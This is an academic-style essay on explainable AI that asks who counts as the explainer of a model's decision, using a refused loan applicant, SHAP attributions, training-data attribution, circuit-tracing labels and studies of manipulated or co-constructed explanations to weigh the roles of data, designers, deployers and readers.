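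Another method, tested on the Wikipedia model, mostly picked sentences that mentioned just one of the two. These may not all be mistakes, since a model could learn a fact partly from such sentences. The methods did better on grammar, with up to 86% of the top ten showing the right construction.

Those models were small, but the results for larger ones are also weak. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

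Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found one reason that attribution methods can miss the documents a model learned from. They taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them that the attribution method TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, while an ordinary keyword search still did well. The standard calculation multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that word. A word predicted with 99% confidence therefore keeps only 1% of its weight, even if it states the fact in question.

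Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points. These methods may therefore improve quickly, but for now a list of influential examples depends heavily on how it was calculated. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody could choose whichever method best supports their claim. A lender that blamed a refusal on five past loans would need to retrain its model without them and check whether the decision changed.

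### Why data are a source and not an explainer

Morreale and colleagues count datasets among the things that jointly produce an explanation. The hockey arena example supports this view, since changing the dataset changed the reasons. But supplying content isn't the same as explaining. A dictionary limits the words a loan officer can use, but we wouldn't say it explained the refusal. A dataset of labelled pictures supplies a similar vocabulary. It can't select the part that matters to this applicant, answer for a mistake, or intend anyone to understand.

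Training texts are a harder case because people wrote them, sometimes to explain. If a lender uses a language model to write a letter refusing credit, the letter might closely follow a guide to credit scoring whose author wanted borrowers to understand lenders' decisions. That author explained how lenders usually decide, but knew nothing about this lender's model and took no position on this refusal. The guide is a source for the letter, much as a textbook is for a teacher.

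People treat a source differently from a finding about the model, so they need to know which one a claim rests on. If the lender in the district example writes that income and district counted equally against the applicant, the applicant might move house for nothing, or complain of discrimination and be told that the model never reads the district. The lender could also write that district played no part, but that would leave out how closely its scores follow the district ratings.

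The explanation can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose that in next year's records, people from districts rated one unit below average have incomes only half a unit below average. The true-to-data shares for the same applicant become −¾ for income and −¼ for district, and anyone comparing the two letters would think the lender had changed its rule. An engineer can make the same mistake. After reading that dogs matter to the "cornfield" category, they might retrain the model to ignore dogs, when the problem was the choice of pictures.

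If the lender recorded its sources as Zhong proposes, it could write that the model used only income, and that in its own records people from the same district have similar incomes. Anyone with access to the model could check the claim about income, but checking the claim about the district would require the lender's records.

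## The designer and the deployer as explainers

A lender that could truthfully cite income, districts or both must choose which to include in its letter to the applicant. It can't determine this from its records or from SHAP. People at the lender, or at the firm that sold it the software, usually make this and many other choices long before the applicant applies.

### What people decide in advance

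At least seven decisions come before any explanation of the refused loan, and each has more than one defensible option.

| Decision | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Why did the lender refuse this loan? | What would get the applicant a loan next time? |
| Reader | The applicant | An auditor |
| Method | SHAP | A search for the smallest change that reverses the decision |
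| Reference point | An approved applicant with a higher income | An approved applicant with the same income |
| Vocabulary | "Income" and "years in current job" | "Finances" and "stability" |
| Number of reasons | One | Two |
| Wording | "Short time in current job" | "Income too low for time in job" |

The designer or deployer can explain the same model's refusal in different ways, but some choices rule out others. For example, if the letter has room for only one factor, they can't use it to explain that income and job tenure work together, so the applicant isn't warned about changing jobs.

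*Beyond Technocratic XAI* organises such decisions under three questions: who needs the explanation, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it. It divides the people who need explanations into four groups: developers, who debug the model; operators such as doctors and bankers, who act on its outputs; validators such as auditors; and subjects, who are affected by the model's decisions.

The paper describes an imagined hospital whose model predicts which patients with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The designers decide to write the explanations for clinicians. Clinicians need reasons that apply to one patient, and the hospital can't run heavy computations, so the designers choose SHAP. Because clinicians are short of time, the designers present the results as a bar chart with three factors: a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood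 pressure (+0.15). They might also add a sentence saying the patient is at high risk mainly because of a recent emergency visit, low sodium and multiple prior readmissions.

The sentence doesn't match the chart. It replaces high blood pressure with prior readmissions, which aren't among the chart's top three. A clinician who read only the sentence would miss a treatable factor and see one that nobody can change. The example is invented and the mismatch may be a slip, but it shows how the last step, putting numbers into words, can change the reasons given.

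Choosing the clinician also means the patient gets no explanation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that institutions often tell people enough to comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it.

The decisions in the table affect all three tasks that Miller assigns to an explainer. The method determines how the software looks for causes, the question and the reference point affect which causes it selects, and the wording conveys them. Some other design choices, such as the letter's typeface, are not part of explaining.

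### Naming the parts of a network

Researchers who study the inside of a network make similar choices, even when no customer is involved. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how a small language model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Software graphed how the features, or readable components, of their replacement model influenced one another. Even after the software removed the less important features, a graph often contained hundreds, so the researchers labelled features by hand and grouped them. They sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

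The researchers grouped features according to the claim they wanted to make. In one example, the model was completing an acronym, and three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. Someone studying how the model writes about technology might have kept them separate.

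Morreale and colleagues criticise the "Michael Jordan" group from this study. Ameisen and colleagues had knowingly included features with mixed meanings in the group, as long as they shared something relevant to the prompt. One of these features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The researchers also tested the group by suppressing it, which had a large effect on the answer "basketball" but a much smaller one on a separate group of features about sport, as their graph had predicted.

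The test is good evidence that these features together help to produce the answer, but not that the name is accurate, because the group would have passed the same test under the label "Michael Jordan and assorted other things". Readers will remember the shorter label the researchers chose.

Language models can now do much of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe the features in such graphs and sort them into named groups. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a description of each group and tried to pick out the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features. It was right 81.8% of the time for the human groups and 81.7% to 84.2% of the time for the automated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Annotating a small graph this way cost about five cents, whereas a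 researcher can spend an hour or two on one.

People still decided what made a group useful and wrote those criteria into the instructions. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the neighbouring southern states might form one group, but Texas should stay separate. The instructions also discouraged groups for punctuation. On arithmetic problems, the resulting labels were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about. People now specify what makes a good group instead of naming each one, much as a lender now writes a template instead of answering each applicant.

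### When the designer has another aim

Sometimes a design decision itself needs explaining. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) separates explanations of a robot's behaviour from explanations of its designer's choices. In the paper's main example, a robot has to reach a flag and recommends a route lined with advertisements. The robot explanation is that the robot is too wide for the gap on the other route. The designer explanation is that the designer narrowed the gap with boxes and started the robot facing the other way so that it would pass the advertisements.

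Both explanations are true, but a user could not infer the advertising from the robot's width. Caglar and colleagues see the same problem in recommendation systems. The system's stated aim is to find products the user will enjoy, but its designer wants the user to spend more. They compare explaining only the system's behaviour to misdirection, because it draws the user's attention away from the designer.

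Their designer explanations have two parts. One shows that every best route for the robot currently passes the advertisements. The other identifies a different choice by the designer that would have allowed a best route without them. A lender could explain its pass mark in the same way. A letter saying that the applicant scored 6 and needed 8 doesn't mention that somebody chose the 8, perhaps to limit losses, or that the same applicant would have got the loan with a pass mark of 6.

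The designer knows the aim best but may want to hide it. Caglar and colleagues therefore think the designer, or a system the designer built or approved, can rarely be an objective explainer. They envisage an outside tool that works for the user and starts from a guess about the designer's goal. In their framework, the designer is thus part of what needs explaining rather than the explainer.

In a test of the idea, 120 people helped robots choose routes. They received a fixed payment, so time spent on advertisements cost them money. One group got no explanations, another got robot explanations, and a third got robot explanations and was also told the designer's aim. When there were two routes to choose from, participants who got only robot explanations avoided the advertisements 55.8% of the time, compared with 18.3% for those who also knew the designer's aim. Those who knew the aim also trusted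 the designer more, with an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for robot explanations alone and 0.65 for no explanations.

The researchers found these results counterintuitive. Participants' comments suggest that some thought they were supposed to help the designer, and each advertisement took only a few seconds of their time. People might react very differently if the designer's aim had led to them being refused a loan. Still, the study shows that telling people about a conflict of interest doesn't guarantee that they will act on it.

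### Choosing among true explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, such as a team debugging its own model, from those in which the two sides have opposing interests. For example, a refused loan applicant may want grounds for a complaint, which the lender would prefer not to supply. A team that gets several different explanations can use whichever helps most. But when interests conflict, the provider can choose which explanation the other side gets by choosing the method.

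The provider can often choose among many explanations for the same decision. A counterfactual explanation, for example, is a change to an applicant's details that would have reversed the decision. Using data on German loan applicants and a single model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person. The provider can also get different explanations by adjusting the method's settings, changing the reference data, or training a slightly different model. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases.

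*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. According to one method, having a bank account would have reversed the decision. According to another, the applicant needed other investments. A third method changed all 14 of the applicant's details, including their sex.

Goethals and colleagues discuss providers who choose a technically correct explanation because it suits them. One motive is profit. A rejected job applicant might learn that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course. Another motive is to keep certain people away. A lender could give easy steps to the applicants it likes and tell others to double their income. The model might treat both groups alike, in which case the discrimination would lie entirely in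 the explanations.

The best-known form of manipulation is fairwashing, which means making an unfair model appear fair. If a bank's model favours one demographic group, the bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have been approved with twice the income, without mentioning that they would also have been approved if they belonged to the favoured group. Some software lets the provider list the features that explanations may mention, so the provider can keep sex out of every explanation by removing it from the list.

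Developers can also build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations make it look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews research on such models, including theoretical limits on what any post-hoc method can be guaranteed to detect. Explanations can still help auditors in practice despite these limits. However, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that outside pressure gives a platform a reason to appear fair, but not necessarily to be fair.

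These studies show what providers could do but don't measure how often they do it. Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can run the model ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing how the model treats different groups. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but it doesn't help a refused applicant decide what to do next.

The possibility of manipulation is also evidence about who is explaining. SHAP can be inaccurate, but it can't choose an answer in order to avoid complaints. A bank that picks "twice the income" from a list of true answers for that reason has made the selection itself. An honest bank also has to select, but it has a better motive. The dishonest bank, like the lender that copied its reasons from a competitor, fails Achinstein's condition but is still accountable for what it told the applicant.

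### Letters that nobody foresaw

Someone who explains a decision usually knows the reason already, but designers often don't know what an explanation will show. Developers run SHAP on their own models to find out what the models rely on. A heat map that highlights the hospital's name on a scan may surprise the people who built the model and chose to use a heat map. They are then learning from the explanation, which makes them look more like explainees.

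With a template, the designers at least know every sentence that might appear and the rule for choosing one. They can also control explanations without predicting them. In Caglar and colleagues' framework, the designer arranges a robot's surroundings so that every best route serves the designer's aim, whichever of its possible goals the robot receives. The designer doesn't need to know which route the robot will take. Similarly, a lender that removes sex from the list of permitted features knows that no letter will mention it, without knowing what any particular letter will say.

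This reply works better for what letters leave out than for what they say. Suppose a clerk's typing error records an applicant as having spent zero years in their job, and the letter cites short tenure. The lender chose a policy of giving the highest-ranked factor as its reason, but nobody there chose to tell this applicant something false. That policy is enough to make the letter the lender's statement, though it doesn't mean that anyone there knew why the model had refused this applicant.

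It may also be hard to tell who made the choices. One firm might train the scoring model, and a second might build the letter generator. A group of programmers might maintain the SHAP software and its default settings, and the lender's compliance department might edit the sentences. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in 1996. Goethals and colleagues add that providers can exploit it by choosing an explanation in which someone else is at fault. A carmaker, for instance, might attribute a crash to human error when its own design was partly responsible.

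Even when many people contribute to an explanation, one party can adopt it as its own. Dozens of people may contribute to a newspaper's front page, but it is still the newspaper's because the newspaper decided to print it. The lender makes a similar decision when it sends the letter, whereas the programmers who set SHAP's defaults took no position on anybody's loan. This reply doesn't cover cases where nobody adopts the explanation. If applicants download a free explanation tool and run it on a public model at home, no organisation has told them anything, and they may have to count as their own explainers.

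Free text is harder to attribute to people because nobody can approve a language model's sentences in advance. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* notes that written explanations can contain invented details, simplifications or selective emphasis, and that polished wording can undermine accountability when an institution uses it to justify refusing a loan.

The lender might still resemble an editor, who chooses the writer, sets the brief, asks for changes and decides what to print. A lender does much the same if it chooses the language model, writes its instructions and has staff check the letters. The writer of an edited article is still the author of most of its words, and the publication takes responsibility for them.

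The comparison depends on somebody reading the text. In an exploratory test, Patel and colleagues had their system annotate 1,000 graphs and used another language model to rate how interesting they were. The researchers then reviewed ten and presented two in the paper. They acted as editors of those two, but nobody vouched for the names in the 990 graphs they didn't review.

A lender that sends every letter unread is closer to a publisher that prints manuscripts without reading them. It still publishes the letters, so it remains the principal in Goffman's sense, but it has little claim to be their author. A lender that used automatic checks would be somewhere in between. Software could catch a letter that contradicts the attributions, as happened in Pratama and Tseng's case, but it might well pass a letter that cites only low income to an applicant who is about to change jobs.

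### The firm that builds and the firm that decides

Bordt and colleagues treat the developer of a system and the organisation that uses it as a single "creator" because their interests typically align. Goethals and colleagues allow that whoever provides the explanations may not own the model. The distinction between designer and deployer matters because the two may have different knowledge as well as different interests.

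Suppose a software company sells a scoring model and a letter generator to 20 lenders. Its designers choose SHAP, write the sentences used in the letters, and set the default reference point to the average of all the lenders' applicants. One lender sets its own pass mark, decides to give a single reason in each letter, and keeps the other default settings. Most of its successful applicants have modest incomes but have been in their jobs for many years. A refused applicant's main weakness relative to them might be a short time in the job, but the letter would cite income because it uses the default comparison.

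The designers know what comparison the software makes but have never seen this lender's applicants, and the lender, which does know them, may not realise that the software compares them with anybody. Neither meant to mislead, but together they produce a letter that neither would have chosen if they had known what the other knew.

The company's designers explain to the lender's staff what the attributions mean, perhaps in a manual, and the lender explains the refusal to the applicant. If the manual leaves out the reference point, the designers have explained their product badly, and the lender is likely to pass the mistake on. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* recommends documenting each method's assumptions and limitations, and keeping a log of when and how people use the explanations. The hospital could have a similar chain, in which a doctor reads the bar chart and then tells a patient why the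 model flagged them. The doctor is also an explainer, and may explain well or badly whatever the quality of the chart.

For the refused applicant, the deployer is the better candidate for explainer, even if the designers wrote every sentence. The lender decided to send the letter, and it can change the settings or stop using the software. If it rewrites the sentences or picks its own reference point, it also takes over part of the designers' role as author. If it keeps the defaults, it adopts them, as a newspaper does when it runs a news agency's story without changes. An applicant who wants to know what their income was compared with is right to ask the lender, even if the lender has to get the answer from the software company.

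## Explanations as joint products

Several authors conclude that an explanation has no single maker. When a loan applicant asks what their income was compared with, for example, the answer may pass from the software's designers through a manual to the lender's staff, and the applicant still has to make sense of it. These authors disagree about how far anyone can separate the contributions. The question matters in practice because fixing a bad explanation requires finding out which part of it was bad.

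### Evidence and its interpretation

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri et al., 2022) divides an explanation into evidence and an interpretation. Evidence is objective information from the model, such as its weights or outputs. An interpretation is a function that gives the evidence a meaning, and applying it to the evidence answers someone's "why" question. On this view, evidence has no meaning by itself, so a list of scores can't misrepresent a model until somebody claims that the scores show something.

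The miniature LIME from the loan example illustrates the division. Its evidence was the lender's scores for the refused applicant and four close variants. One interpretation is that income and tenure each add a fixed number of points, and another is that the model multiplies them. Both fit all five scores exactly, so the scores can't show which is right. Choosing between them requires a case where their predictions differ. For example, an applicant with income level 3 and no time in the job would score 3 if the model adds and 0 if it multiplies. Rizzo and colleagues compare interpretations to scientific hypotheses and want them to be testable.

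They also give each part its own measure. Explanatory potential belongs to the evidence and is the extent to which it plays a part in the steps that lead from the model's input to its output. Researchers could count how many steps the evidence affects, or estimate how much of each step it affects. Faithfulness belongs to the interpretation and is the extent to which it accurately describes what the model does at a given step. Rizzo and colleagues suggest combining the two like this:

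faithfulness of the explanation = sum, over the steps, of (explanatory potential × faithfulness of the interpretation)

Suppose we treat the lender's model as two steps, working out the score and comparing it with the pass mark. The evidence fully covers the scoring step but contains no information about the pass mark, so its explanatory potential is 1 for scoring and 0 for the comparison. If the "adding" interpretation has a faithfulness of 0.6 for the scoring step, the explanation's total score is 1 × 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. Switching to "multiplying" raises this to 1. No interpretation of these five scores can raise the comparison step's contribution above 0.

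The 0.6 is invented, and Rizzo and colleagues have no general procedure for finding such numbers. For SHAP, they propose measuring explanatory potential as the fraction of all possible nearby cases that the software ran. They acknowledge that there may be infinitely many nearby cases, which would make the fraction zero no matter how many it ran. But they offer the calculation only as an example, and the division into evidence and interpretation is useful without it.

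Many language models use numbers called attention weights to determine how much to draw on each word of the input, and researchers have often taken a large weight to mean that the word mattered to the output. Rizzo and colleagues report that later research disproved this interpretation. The weights themselves were correct, so an engineer who had relied on them would need to reinterpret them but not measure them again.

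Under this scheme, the model and the explanation method produce evidence, and people supply the interpretation, sometimes long in advance. SHAP's designers did this when they proposed that a sum of separate contributions can stand in for a complex model near one case.

### A record for every claim

Zhong divides the work into five roles. Three draw on the data, the model and its output. An optional fourth covers additional analysis, such as running SHAP or searching for a change that would reverse the decision. The fifth, aggregation, involves selecting from the resulting claims and wording them for a particular reader.

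Every claim gets a record that lists its source, the operation that produced it, the claim itself, the earlier records it relies on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. The table shows the five roles in the refused loan example, where the applicant asks what would have got them the loan.

| Role | Claim | Source or operation |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the data | Years in the current job go back to zero when the applicant changes jobs | The lender's definition of the field |
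| Interpreting the model | The score is income level times years in the job, and 8 is enough | The lender's rule |
| Interpreting the output | This applicant scored 6 | The model's result for the application |
| Additional analysis | Income level 3 would have been enough, assuming the same three years in the job | A search for changes that reverse the decision |
| Aggregation | "Your income was too low" | Selection and wording for the letter |

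The roles describe operations, so one person or program can perform several of them. Zhong assigns them according to where a claim came from. A rule that the model itself follows belongs to interpreting the model, but an identical-looking rule from a simpler model fitted afterwards belongs to additional analysis. Aggregation must not add claims of its own. If a language model writes the letter and comes up with a new reason, that reason needs support from one of the other roles before it can go out.

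With such a record, the applicant who moved to a better-paid job and then scored 0 could find out what had gone wrong. The claim about income assumed that the applicant would still have three years in the job, and leaving that out of the letter was a failure of aggregation. But if nobody had recorded that a new job resets the count, the mistake came earlier, in interpreting the data, and whoever worded the letter had no warning that its advice was risky.

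Zhong's framework also allows for claims with no recorded source. If a loan officer added "unstable career" to the letter because of a private hunch, Zhong would mark the claim as unresolved instead of forcing it into one of the roles. However, none of the framework's seven entries is for the person who made a choice, and an eighth would fix this. Without it, an investigator could learn that SHAP had compared the applicant with the average of all applicants but not who had decided on that comparison.

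So far the evidence for the framework is thin. Zhong applied it to three published methods. No second person checked the assignments, and the work involved no users. Two people might well assign the same operation to different roles, and Zhong proposes testing this with independent coders. Zhong also points out that a method can fit the framework perfectly and still give wrong explanations.

### What the reader adds

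Zhong lets the recipient ask a follow-up question, which starts another round of the process. Research on co-construction gives the recipient a larger part. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) describes explainer and explainee as building understanding together. Each monitors what the other has understood and adapts their contributions accordingly, which researchers call scaffolding. Even the explanandum can change during the dialogue. An applicant who begins by asking about the refusal may realise that they need to know whether they can safely change jobs.

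*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who seems to understand but reveals three turns later that they want more information. An explainer who assesses a loan applicant only once, at the start, would miss this. *Social Explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026) bases its approach to explainability on social interaction, which it emphasises follows patterns, proceeds in increments and uses several channels. A loan officer could therefore learn as much from an applicant's frown as from a question.

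Fichtel and colleagues tested whether a language model can explain in this way. They had 277 people talk to Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. The researchers told the model to explain the topic and, for some participants, also to monitor and scaffold. Participants rated the version with the added instructions as more co-constructive, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.7 for the plain version, but they understood no more. They answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.1% for the plain version.

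This is weak evidence against co-construction, because the model wasn't very good at co-constructing explanations. In the few conversations where participants signalled that they hadn't understood, its next explanations became easier to read on two of the topics but much harder on Quarto. Participants who did more of the explaining also tended to score slightly higher, as co-construction would predict, though people who understand a topic well may simply explain more.

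Readers contribute to an explanation even when they can't reply to it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports a study in which 316 people examined explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some saw a chart of SHAP values for an applicant and answered ten questions about it. Six of the questions couldn't be answered from the chart, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". For example, the chart showed that a feature had counted against the applicant, but not whether increasing it would help. People who received only the chart and a short note recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions.

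In earlier interviews, the researchers saw how such mistakes arise. One participant assumed that features with negative contributions must have low values, and concluded that the applicant should raise them. That would be bad advice if the feature were the number of recent loans. Showing people several kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably help, because some took any apparent agreement between the charts as proof that they had read the first one correctly.

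A chatbot helped much more. It told people when the chart couldn't answer a question, explained why, and showed them another explanation that could. In a later test without the chatbot, people who had used it recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 49.7% for people who had used a version that gave only the warning.

An applicant may therefore come away from a letter with advice that nobody at the lender gave. The lender supplied "income: −7" and the applicant added "so a better-paid job will fix it", but the applicant may well remember both as the lender's explanation.

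### Explanations that do not exist beforehand

All these accounts assume that the model, the tools and the people exist separately before they come together. Morreale and colleagues draw on Karen Barad's philosophy of agential realism to question this assumption. They describe three ways of thinking about explanation, each named after something light does.

- **Refraction** is their name for treating the tool as a lens on what is already in the model. People think this way when they say that a heat map shows where a model "looked".
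- **Reflection** treats the tool as a distorting mirror. Someone who calls SHAP values a rough approximation of the model's real reasoning is thinking of a mirror.
- **Diffraction** is the way waves spread and overlap after passing through narrow openings. Light that passes through two slits forms bright and dark bands on a screen. The bands aren't stored in the light or in either slit, because they depend on the whole arrangement. Explanations similarly emerge from a model, a tool, a person and a setting together.

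Morreale and colleagues prefer diffraction. They use Barad's term "agential cut" for the temporary boundary that a practice draws between what observes and what is observed. The cut brings some things into view and leaves others out. An applicant who asks why a colleague with the same income got a loan makes a cut that reveals tenure and hides income. The practice also changes the person explaining. A loan officer who has worked through this refusal may look at the next application differently.

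They argue that the lens and the mirror both assume the model contains something people could understand if they saw it clearly. They cite the theorist M. Beatrice Fazi, who argues that human and machine abstractions have no common measure, so opening the black box might reveal nothing anyone could translate. They also cite Méloux and colleagues' finding that incompatible explanations of one small network can all pass the usual tests.

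Barad's philosophy is inspired by quantum mechanics, particularly Niels Bohr's view that what physicists observe of a particle depends on the measuring apparatus. *On "agential realism" and ontology of quantum mechanics* (2023) calls this a wrong interpretation of quantum mechanics, and notes that Faye, a specialist on Bohr, also rejects Barad's reading of him. Given this criticism, Morreale and colleagues can't rely on physics to show that the observer and the observed are inseparable, so their case has to rest on what happens when people explain models. The criticism doesn't refute them, since a scoring model isn't a quantum system and they use the two slits mainly as a metaphor.

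### Changing one ingredient at a time

A simple way to test for inseparability is to change one ingredient, hold the others fixed and see whether the result changes.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model: the pass mark falls from 8 to 6 | The applicant and the method | There is no refusal left to explain |
| The method's reference point | The model and the applicant | The main reason can switch from income to tenure |
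| The interpretation of five scores | The scores | The predicted score for the applicant's new job is 3 or 0 |
| The reader's preparation | The kind of chart | Readers recognise 65.7% of unanswerable questions instead of 28.7% |

Researchers can detect the difference each ingredient makes. Morreale and colleagues rely on comparisons like these themselves. They imagine a developer using an interface to find out what a music-generating model has learned about "sacred" music. The developer changes the word to "religious", or leaves out the training songs from one region, and compares the results. If organs and choirs appear only when those songs are in the training data, the developer has learned what the songs contribute.

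Turning such differences into shares is much harder. Suppose an applicant will avoid a harmful job change only if the letter mentions tenure and the applicant knows that a new job resets it. If either condition is already met, adding the other makes all the difference. Shapley's rule would average the two cases and give the letter and the knowledge half the credit each, but this split reflects only that both were necessary, and doesn't mean that the applicant did half the explaining.

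Rizzo and colleagues' formula has the same feature because it multiplies evidence by interpretation. If either is worthless, the step's total is zero, however good the other is. Asking what percentage of the result came from the evidence is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length, which has no good answer even though anyone can measure the length.

In some cases, the other ingredients can't be held fixed either. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a system that lets people rewrite the rules in an explanation, and the AI's predictions then change to match. One participant said it was as if the AI thought the way they did. Another, who was predicting house prices, considered just following the AI after it kept rejecting the age attribute. By the end of such a session, the explanation, the model and the person's opinions may all have changed in response to one another, and restoring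 an earlier version of the rules from a backup would not undo any change in the person's opinions.

Every real conversation has this problem, because a person can hear an explanation for the first time only once. Xuan and colleagues avoided it by comparing different groups of people, but their result is an average, so we can't use it to work out how much of one person's understanding came from the chatbot. Morreale and colleagues' claim that contributions are inseparable is therefore most convincing for a single conversation and least convincing for a fixed letter, which the lender can send to one applicant after another while changing a word at a time.

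### Interventions on a network

Successful interventions challenge the Baradian view more directly. Ameisen and colleagues' graph correctly predicted what would happen when they suppressed the "Michael Jordan" features. If the explanation had come into existence only when the researchers interpreted the model, it would be hard to understand why it predicted what the model would do next. Someone who thought the label was nonsense would get the same result by suppressing the same features.

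Morreale and colleagues can answer that people had already shaped both the replacement model and the groups of features. An intervention can also push a network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use, where its behaviour may reveal little about its ordinary decisions.

This is a good reply about the label, because the label's accuracy depends partly on what people mean by it. But the effect of the suppression doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation once someone has specified which features to suppress, by how much and on which prompt.

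The incompatible explanations that Méloux and colleagues found don't undermine this distinction, because several explanations can be acceptable without all of them being acceptable. Several algorithms passed their tests, but an algorithm that gave the wrong output for some pair of inputs would have failed, even if a researcher preferred it.

Morreale and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that an explanation gains credibility if different methods repeatedly converge on it. Unless the methods share a mistake, the most natural reason for them to converge is that something about the model constrains them all. Intervening on the model can help tell these possibilities apart, because a prediction that rests only on a shared mistake will probably fail the test.

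### Whether anyone still explains

If the model, the data, the tools, the people and the setting all produce the explanation, "the explainer" might seem to refer to everything and therefore to nobody in particular. A lender could even use this as an excuse, and tell a misled applicant that the letter had emerged from a complicated arrangement. (Who should answer for such a letter is a separate question, which doesn't depend only on who contributed to it.)

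People can contribute to an explanation without giving it, just as a dictionary can, so the objection is wrong to assume that every contributor shares in giving it. When a patient describes their symptoms, a laboratory tests their blood, and a doctor tells the patient what is wrong and why, the doctor gives the explanation.

The joint accounts are mostly compatible with this. Fichtel and colleagues keep the roles of explainer and explainee even though both shape the result. Zhong describes an analyst giving an account to a recipient. Morreale and colleagues still place an explainer inside the arrangement, and they hold researchers accountable for how they set it up.

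The objection is stronger when the parties work something out that none of them could have explained alone. Suppose the refused applicant meets a loan officer who knows the rule but nothing about the applicant's plans. The applicant mentions a job offer at income level 3, the officer remembers that a new job resets the years to zero, and together they realise that accepting the offer would lower the score to 0. It would be odd to insist that only one of them explained why the offer was risky.

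Even so, they contributed different things. Only the officer could vouch for the rule, and only the applicant could vouch for the job offer. If the applicant turned the offer down and later learned that the advice was wrong, the two of them could still check whether the officer had misremembered the rule or the applicant had misread the offer.

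## Who is responsible for an explanation

Suppose the applicant turns down the better-paid job because the loan officer misremembered the rule. The officer made the mistake, but the applicant will probably complain to the lender, which can correct the advice and perhaps pay compensation. So finding the cause of a bad explanation doesn't settle who has to correct it. It doesn't settle who is responsible for the refusal either, since either a correct or a mistaken refusal can come with a good or bad explanation.

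### Errors in the decision and in the explanation

The lender could let an applicant down in several ways.

| What happened | The refusal | The letter | What caused the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk typed zero years instead of three for an applicant with income level 3, who should have scored 9 | Wrong | Accurate about what the model did | The clerk's typing |
| The letter gave only low income as the reason, and the applicant then changed jobs | Right under the rule | True but misleading | The limit of one reason per letter |
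| A language model wrote that the applicant had too little in savings, which the scoring model never considers | Right under the rule | False | The language model, and the lack of any check on its text |

The applicant whose details the clerk mistyped needs a new decision, and rewording the letter won't help. The applicants who got the misleading letter or the invented reason need a better explanation rather than a new decision, because the lender would refuse them again under the same rule.

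The last column lists causes, but not every cause can be held accountable. The language model caused the false reason about savings, but it can't compensate anybody. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes eight meanings of responsibility, including causing an outcome, having a duty to prevent it, owing people a justification, deserving blame and owing compensation. The language model is responsible only as a cause. The lender may owe the applicant a justification and compensation even if none of its staff deserves blame, much as employers often have to pay for damage their employees cause at work.

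### How an explanation could misdirect blame

Supporters of explainable AI often argue that explanations help people trace responsibility to whoever built or used a system. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can make this harder.

One argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons someone acted on. We blame a loan officer more for refusing an applicant out of spite than for misreading a form, although the applicant goes without a loan either way. A system that gives reasons for its decisions looks as if it acted on them, so people may blame it as they would blame the officer. Explanations can also make a system seem more capable, which may lead people to blame it more, since the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory holds that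 people blame those who they think could have prevented the harm.

Explanations may also make the applicant look responsible. Researchers have recommended counterfactual explanations, such as "income level 3 would have been enough", partly because they give people some control over what happens next. On one influential account, humans have meaningful control of a system only if somebody understands what it can do and how it affects the world. An applicant who has received an explanation may seem to have this understanding. If the applicant then moves to a better-paid job and scores 0, others may think the applicant knew how the system worked and is solely to blame.

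Lima and colleagues think this control is mostly an illusion. Telling loan applicants that they lack collateral doesn't help them get any, and a heat map can show which part of an image mattered without showing how the model used it. They also warn that designers could exploit the illusion to shift blame onto the algorithm or the applicant. A provider that can choose among several true explanations could pick one that makes the applicant seem at fault.

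Their remedies include choosing models that people can read over models that need post-hoc explanations, and having systems state that they are not agents. They also want legislation that assigns duties before harm occurs, because they doubt designers will take on those duties voluntarily. They accept that other people may share responsibility, for example if someone uses a system for a harmful purpose that its designers couldn't have foreseen.

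### Testing the effect of explanations on blame

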